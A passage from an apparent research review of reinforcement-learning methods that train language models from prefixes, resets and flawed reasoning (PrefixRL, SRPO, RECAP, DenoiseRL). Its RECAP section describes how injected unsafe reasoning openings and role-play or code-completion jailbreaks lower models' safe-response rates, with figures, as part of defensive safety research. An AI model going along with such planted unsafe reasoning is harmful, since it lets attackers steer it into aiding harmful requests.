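- The friendship problem asks when 300 people can add friendships until everyone has the same number of friends.
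- The geometry problem projects a sphere onto a plane.

The first two are both about how many connections each member of a network can have, while the third is unrelated.

Training the model on the league problem with the solved friendship problem placed in front brought pass@4 to 63% on the league problem. It also brought pass@4 to 60% on the friendship problem, although the reward depended only on the league problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the league problem alone reached 18% on that problem and had little effect on the friendship problem. Putting an unrelated problem in front gave about the same result as putting nothing there.

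Training barely raised the probability the model gave to the text of the friendship solution, so the model had not simply memorized it. The probability of a different solution, which the model had found itself, rose more.

This is the most surprising result in the paper, but it comes from one related pair of problems and two unrelated pairs. The set-up also differs from PrefixRL's usual one, because a solved example of another problem is closer to a hint than to the first part of an answer.

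How hard these problems were is also unclear. The main text gives a pass@32 below 1% for all three, while the appendix lists pass@16 values of 0.119, 0.074 and 0.063. These are consistent only if the appendix values are percentages. If they are fractions, the model could already solve the problems fairly often, and ordinary reinforcement learning should have had more correct solutions to learn from.

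### Two attempts to reproduce the gains

Later in 2026, two papers ran their own versions of PrefixRL as a baseline. *Max Out GRPO Signal* tested on hard problems held out from training, using the same compute for each method. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) averaged results across three mathematics benchmarks. The table gives success rates for one attempt.

| Model | Test | Ordinary GRPO | PrefixRL version |
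|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | held-out hard problems | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | three benchmarks | 27.8 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | three benchmarks | 23.5 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | three benchmarks | 17.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, which partly replicates the original result, PrefixRL beat fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning by 3.1 points. But the fixed prefixes soon made many problems too easy, while other problems remained unsolved. Adjusting the prefix length during training raised the score to 48.2, or to 44.8 without a schedule that shrank the prefixes to zero. The compute budget doesn't include measuring how hard each problem is, which the adjustable method requires before it starts.

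The results in the other rows partly fail to replicate the original finding. On the training problems themselves, the 7B model scored 1.0% with ordinary GRPO and 4.0% with PrefixRL, a far smaller gain than the 45 points that Setlur and colleagues report. This version took its prefixes from the dataset's reference solutions instead of the model's own, used one prefix per problem instead of three, and made four passes over the data instead of about 13. Each of these changes could weaken the effect. Both papers also propose a competing method, which gave the researchers less reason to tune this baseline carefully.

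Agrawal and colleagues conclude that back-generalization depends on model size, because the two smaller models didn't benefit. But they trained each of those models only once, and the 3B model's score fell by just 0.1 points. *Max Out GRPO Signal* reports the opposite pattern for its own method, which gained 22.2 points over GRPO with a 0.6B model and 9.2 with a 4B model.

### Should training correct for the prefix?

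Agrawal and colleagues also object to PrefixRL in principle. Masking determines which tokens the model learns from, but the model still learns to write them after a prefix that it won't have at test time. They therefore weight each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability without the prefix to its probability with it.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts alone and once in four attempts with help. In the analysis of whole answers, this correction multiplies the weight of a success by 0.004 on average and the weight of a failure by 1.33. A success the model could have achieved alone keeps most of its weight, while one that copies the help loses nearly all of it.

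Their method scored 31.7 with the 7B model, 3.3 points above their version of PrefixRL. This supports the objection, but the correction also removes most of the positive signal that the prefix was meant to provide. With the 3B model, the corrected method solved only 1.3% of the training problems without help, compared with 4.5% for PrefixRL, even though it did better on new problems.

POPE also scored higher than PrefixRL in this comparison, with 30.3 for the 7B model. POPE has no such correction either, and differs from PrefixRL mainly in putting the partial solution in the prompt, so the lack of a correction can't be the only reason for PrefixRL's low score.

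### Other explanations for the gains

A prefix may give the model a plan as well as a good starting state. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found that, in number puzzles, the opening of a successful solution often contains the plan for the rest. The model completed 1.7% of attempts when given only the puzzle's state (the numbers left and the first operation), and 99.8% when given a successful explanation in words. The prefixes in PrefixRL contain up to 80% of a long solution, so some may include the whole plan or even the answer.

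The model may therefore be memorizing the answers to particular training problems. The question is the same with and without the prefix, so a model that memorized the answer would improve in both cases. The gains on AIME and HMMT show that the model learns more than this, but not how much of the 45-point gain on the training problems comes from memorized answers.

In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 64 programming problems and tested it on increasingly distant tasks, from the same problems in another language to unrelated problems. Adding hints made learning faster, but among runs that had learned the original problems equally well, those with hints transferred less to distant problems. The hints were in the prompt, so the result may not apply to prefixes.

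Another possibility is that prefixes help by making the model explore. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model improved when it trained on prefixes written by models with one or two billion parameters. The benefit grew with the number of attempts, and the model's entropy stayed higher early in training. The paper's explanation is that an unfamiliar opening pushes the model away from its usual line of reasoning. This could account for some of PrefixRL's gains in pass@k, but it fits less well with the jump in success once a prefix reaches a key step, and with the weaker results when Qwen was given Llama's prefixes.

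The model may also come to depend on help. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* found that correct answers relied increasingly on the hints during training, unless the hints were chosen for how well success would carry over to attempts without them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When All Rollouts Fail*, similarly object that prefixes can put a model in states it can't reach alone. Their alternative uses a teacher model that is given the solution. At each step, the student picks only from tokens that are likely under both models, so the answer stays close to what it might have written alone. This produced a correct answer for up to 80% of the groups in which every ordinary attempt had failed. They compared their method with Prefix-RFT but not with PrefixRL, which also trains on problems without prefixes and so may cause less dependence.

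*From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) trained agents in three simulated environments, starting them from states in a teacher's trajectories. In all three, this gave the best chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, but agents that first imitated the teacher and then used reinforcement learning were sometimes more reliable on a single attempt. In Setlur and colleagues' mathematics experiments, by contrast, PrefixRL beat that combination even on a single attempt.

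## Restarting from failed or flawed reasoning

PrefixRL keeps a rare correct solution and discards the wrong answers that came before it, but wrong answers can also supply starting states. Restarting just before a mistake and trying several continuations shows how much that decision mattered. If the learner restarts after the mistake, it has to find and correct the error, which is useful practice because the model will still make errors.

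Methods that restart before the mistake mostly use the learner's own recent answers. These states are only marginally off-policy, because the current policy has just reached them itself. Methods that restart after the mistake more often use flawed reasoning from another model.

### What a partial answer is worth

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, however good or bad each step was. PPO's value network should do better, but *VinePPO* found that such networks barely beat random guessing at ranking alternative next steps. It replaces their predictions with the average reward of K fresh continuations from each partial answer. Because the only reward comes at the end and adding text involves no randomness, the advantage of a step is the difference between two values:

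advantage of a step = V(text including the step) − V(text before the step)

These estimates are correct on average even with K = 1, but they are noisy. If a partial answer leads to success half the time, the average of eight continuations has a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.25. One comparison can't detect a step that lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, though it will usually detect one that ruins the answer. In *VinePPO*'s measurements on mathematics problems, all but a few decisive steps hardly changed the chance of success.

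The extra sampling takes a lot of compute. For an answer with ten equal steps, eight continuations from the start of each step contain as much text as 44 full answers. *VinePPO* uses this text only to measure values and trains on the original answer. The sampling makes each update slower than in PPO, but *VinePPO* needs fewer updates. With models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, it matched the best accuracy of PPO and other baselines in as little as a third of the time.

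Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, get more answers from the same amount of text by arranging them in a tree, and train on all of them. If the model writes four opening segments, four continuations of each opening, and four endings for each continuation, it produces 64 complete answers from 84 segments, whereas 64 separate answers would take 192. The value of an opening is the average reward of the 16 answers that contain it, and the method compares each segment only with others that continue the same text.

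This method, SPO-tree, beat GRPO by 7 to 11 percentage points on MATH500 when answers were limited to 2,000 or 4,000 tokens. Those limits are tight for long reasoning, so some of the gain may come from shorter answers.

According to *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025), tree methods differ mainly in where they branch. *TreeAdv* (2026) branches where the model is uncertain about the next token. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) builds trees for agents and gives the steps before a branch some of the credit for what happens after it.

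### Resetting to the first mistake

Samanta and colleagues restart only from failed answers. Their model writes each answer as a series of separate thoughts, so there are natural places to return to. For each problem, training works as follows:

1. Sample answers until one is wrong. Set that one aside, and keep sampling until there are four others.
2. Choose a thought in the wrong answer.
3. Reset the model to the point just before that thought, and sample four continuations.
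4. Calculate advantages separately for the four ordinary answers and the four continuations, mask the shared prefix, and update the model.

Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) chooses the thought at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) tells the model that its final answer was wrong and has it name the first faulty thought. A random choice often falls after the first error. For example, if the first error is in the fifth of 17 thoughts, RRPO starts from a prefix without the error only 29% of the time.

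Samanta and colleagues also tried generating all eight answers from resets, using either one prefix or two. Keeping four of the eight as ordinary answers worked better on most benchmarks.

### What an oracle would save

Samanta and colleagues use a theorem about CPI to explain why the choice of state could matter so much. They call a state improvable if some action in it has an advantage of at least τ, and p is the share of the current policy's states that are improvable. They then compare a single CPI update with and without a hypothetical oracle that identifies improvable states.

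| | Random resets | Resets chosen with the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Samples needed | N/(τ²p²) | N/τ² |
| Guaranteed improvement | τ²p²/(8HR) | τ²p/(16HR) |

H is the horizon, R is the largest reward per step, and N depends on the size of the problem but not on p or τ.

Suppose 10% of the states are improvable and the rest offer almost no gain. Without the oracle, the learner estimates an average advantage over all states, which may be as small as 0.1τ, while with the oracle it estimates the advantage in improvable states alone, which is at least τ. The noise is the same in both cases, so measuring an advantage ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples, for example 100,000 roll-outs instead of 1,000.

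The oracle also allows larger updates. If the policy changes in only a fraction p = 10% of states, an update has about a tenth as much effect on which states the learner visits, so CPI can safely take a step about ten times larger. The guaranteed improvement also grows by a factor of 1/p, or ten, though the constants in the theorem reduce this to five.

In exchange, the learner has to find the improvable states by drawing states at random and querying the oracle about each one. This takes ten queries per improvable state, or 10,000 queries for 1,000 roll-outs, which is worthwhile if a query takes much less work than a roll-out.

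Samanta and colleagues construct a one-step problem in which a learner with random resets and too few samples has at least an 18% chance of estimating that the better policy offers no improvement. The saving in samples is therefore not just a product of a loose proof.

Still, the theorem's setting differs considerably from SRPO. The theorem covers one update, and its improved policy takes new actions only in improvable states, so that policy would need the oracle every time it acts. SRPO trains a single network, where a change made for one state affects others. RRPO also differs somewhat from the theorem's random method because it draws only from failed answers. Improvable states are probably more common there, so the oracle should have a smaller advantage over RRPO than over the random method.

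### Ten benchmarks and a coding test

Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 400 olympiad mathematics problems, with three training runs per method, and tested them on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science, strategy questions and common sense. SRPO had the best average on seven benchmarks for Qwen and six for OLMo. The table shows some of the scores in percent.

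| Model and benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, olympiad mathematics | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| OLMo, StrategyQA | 55.0 | 62.0 | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| OLMo, CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 74.8 |
| OLMo, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

No method improved Qwen on olympiad problems, the only kind it trained on, while SRPO gained 15 points on common sense and 19 on physics. This is strange, because better credit assignment in mathematics should help with mathematics first. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 12 points for SRPO on Qwen's physics score and 26 points for RRPO on OLMo's CommonsenseQA score. Perhaps some runs mainly learned to handle the unusual thought-by-thought format, which would raise scores on every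 subject without improving reasoning.

The baselines included SPO-tree, whose large advantage over GRPO did not reappear. With Qwen, it scored 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and 25.1% on olympiad problems, almost the same as GRPO. The 400 training problems may have been too few for it to help.

The coding test gives clearer evidence for choosing the reset state carefully. OLMo trained on 383 problems from LiveCodeBench, with some of each problem's unit tests held back for evaluation. SRPO reached a higher pass rate than GRPO and RRPO, and matched their pass rates two to three times as fast, while RRPO did about as well as GRPO. Since training and evaluation used the same problems, these results provide little evidence about performance on new ones. SRPO processed only 8% more tokens than GRPO, but each update took about 50% longer because the continuations can't begin until the model has failed and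 identified a mistake.

### When the model blames the wrong step

Samanta and colleagues checked how well the model finds its own mistakes by having Claude Opus 4.5 mark the first error in failed coding answers. About half of SRPO's resets were at or before that error, and the rest came after it, leaving the error in the prefix.

At least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time when the prefix excluded the error, compared with 16.3% when the prefix included it. Restarting after the error is therefore less effective but still useful, because the model sometimes repairs the error. In practice, SRPO mixes restarts from before and after the mistake. In 98% of cases the model named a thought without writing any analysis, so a little reasoning beforehand might improve the choice with little extra compute.

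Most resets in the coding run still produced no training signal, because 65–88% of the groups of continuations had identical outcomes during training, usually all failures, compared with 31–66% of the ordinary groups. Resetting to the learner's own states can't produce a signal when the model can't solve the rest of the problem from any point in its answer. The problem shrank as training went on, and the success rate of continuations rose from 3.9% to 12.5%.

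### Starting from unsafe reasoning

Starting training from states that follow a mistake can help because real models make mistakes, and an attacker may also deliberately put flawed reasoning into a model's context. The bounds for CPI and PSDP give no reason to start from such states, since under those bounds a sample is wasted if it starts in a state that good policies never visit.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, show that flawed reasoning can easily mislead a model that continues from it. They gave a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model harmful requests, each with the first 200 words of a much weaker model's reasoning about it. The share of responses that GPT-4o judged safe fell from 72.2% to 35.1%.

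RECAP includes such openings in training. For a harmful request, the opening comes from a model with weak safety training and leans towards complying. For a harmless request that sounds dangerous, it comes from a model tuned to refuse too readily. The model being trained continues the reasoning and writes a response, and the reward depends only on that response. To earn a high reward, the model has to depart from the opening's reasoning. The opening is up to 500 words, and the loss excludes its tokens.

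Peng and colleagues used 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones and 3,000 mathematics problems. They never added openings to the mathematics problems, and found that adding them to about half of the safety prompts worked best. The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A jailbreak is a request that hides its harmful purpose, for example in a role-play.

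| Test | Original model | Ordinary RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: safe responses | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same requests after an unsafe opening | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| WildJailbreak: safe responses | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| XSTest: helpfulness on harmless requests | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| MATH-500 | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

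Ordinary training made the model safer but less helpful, and RECAP avoided this trade-off. RECAP also helped against jailbreaks, even though that test does not supply the opening of the model's reasoning, which resembles the back-generalization in PrefixRL. Math scores did not fall, although the difference on AIME is a single problem. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, RECAP and ordinary training tied on plain harmful requests and on XSTest, but RECAP again did better on jailbreaks, scoring 91.7% against 77.6%.

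In a harsher test, Peng and colleagues replaced the Llama model's entire reasoning with unsafe text. The model still responded safely 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after ordinary training. Because it had no chance to correct the reasoning before responding, it must have learned to disregard unsafe reasoning as well as to correct it.

Attacks that disguise a harmful request as a code-completion task still succeeded 15–21% of the time against models trained with RECAP, down from 37–48% after ordinary training. RECAP needs a supply of suitably flawed reasoning and a reward that reliably recognizes a good response. Peng and colleagues expect recovery in mathematics to be harder, because it is less clear which flawed solutions are worth learning to correct.

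### Making easy problems hard again

Two papers from 2026 address the opposite problem from PrefixRL: math questions that the model already answers correctly almost every time. If a model solves a question 98% of the time, all 16 answers in a group are correct 72% of the time, and GRPO gets no training signal from those groups. Both papers make the model continue from an incorrect start to a solution, which makes the question harder, so more groups include wrong answers.

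In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) selected 2,147 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved in at least 121 of 128 attempts, but not all. They took one wrong answer to each problem and cut it at the point where the model's chance of still reaching the right answer was closest to 50%. Training from these prefixes raised the average score on five benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%, while training on the same problems without prefixes raised it only to 40.7%. Training on harder problems, which the model solved about half the time, gave 44.0%, so the easy problems with wrong openings were about as useful as the harder ones.

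Where the wrong answers were cut made little difference, since cutting every one in half gave 44.3%. As the model improves, it learns to recover from the old prefixes. Collecting new failures partway through training raised the score slightly further, to 45.0%.

As a side effect, this training makes the model rely less on the opening it is given, whether right or wrong. Kim and colleagues gave the models the first 30% of an answer on problems that they solved only some of the time. A wrong opening lowered the original model's success rate by 12.0 points and the trained model's by only 6.5. But a correct opening raised the original model's success rate by 20.0 points and the trained model's by only 12.1.

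In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) take the wrong openings from a weaker model and adjust their length for each problem, aiming for a success rate of 75%. If the model being trained succeeds every time, the next opening contains 5 percentage points more of the wrong answer. If it succeeds half the time, the next opening contains 5 points less. They compared several kinds of opening using Qwen3-4B-Base.

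| Opening | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 39.6% |
| Correct reasoning from the weaker model | 36.6% |
| Random tokens | 40.5% |
| The model's own mistakes from before training | 40.7% |
| The weaker model's mistakes | 42.2% |

Random tokens produced about a third of the gain, even though they contain no reasoning to correct. Some of the benefit may therefore come from adjusting each problem's difficulty, or from Xu and colleagues' practice of replacing problems once their difficulty has settled. Responses during training were almost twice as long as with GRPO, so longer reasoning may also have helped. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the approach also raised agents' success rate in unfamiliar environments from 79.9% to 88.1%.

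Training from the weaker model's correct openings worked less well than training without openings. Similarly, in RECAP, training from safe openings left the model less safe than ordinary training did. These results differ from PrefixRL's because the models could already earn rewards without help. A correct opening then makes the task too easy, since the model can succeed just by continuing it. Correct openings are useful when a model almost always fails, but once it almost always succeeds, wrong openings are useful instead.

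### Does practising from mistakes teach mistakes?

*Reflective Recovery* (2026) fine-tunes a model on corrections to its own wrong openings. Each corrected answer still contains the error, so ordinary fine-tuning on it would make the wrong opening more likely. The paper masks the openings to avoid reinforcing them.

In GRPO, the risk of reinforcing a flawed opening depends on how the answers are grouped. If every answer in a group continues the same flawed opening, the advantages add up to zero, so their effects on the opening largely cancel even without masking. But if a group contains one answer that recovers from a flawed opening and seven ordinary attempts that fail, the recovered answer has a large positive advantage, and without masking, training would also reinforce the flawed opening.

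Masking removes this direct effect, but others remain. As in PrefixRL, training only on continuations can still change how the model begins its answers. Recovery training can also weaken the pressure to avoid mistakes. Suppose a model always succeeds if it avoids a certain error and succeeds 10% of the time after making it. The error then lowers its chance of success by 90 percentage points, and ordinary training strongly discourages it. If the model learns to recover 90% of the time, the error lowers that chance by only 10 points, and the pressure to avoid it is one-ninth as strong.

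The results so far show little sign of harm, since RECAP and the method of Kim and colleagues both improved performance from the ordinary start. However, the scores are based only on final answers, so they don't distinguish a model that starts well from one that starts badly and corrects itself. Correcting a bad start usually takes more tokens, but for RECAP at least, total response length stayed close to that of ordinary training.

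Training only from flawed reasoning is risky, and the clearest evidence comes from RECAP. When every safety prompt began with unsafe reasoning, the model was less safe than when some prompts had ordinary starts, because it didn't learn to begin safely on its own. Kim and colleagues also trained only from failed openings and didn't have this trouble, but their model could already begin those problems well.
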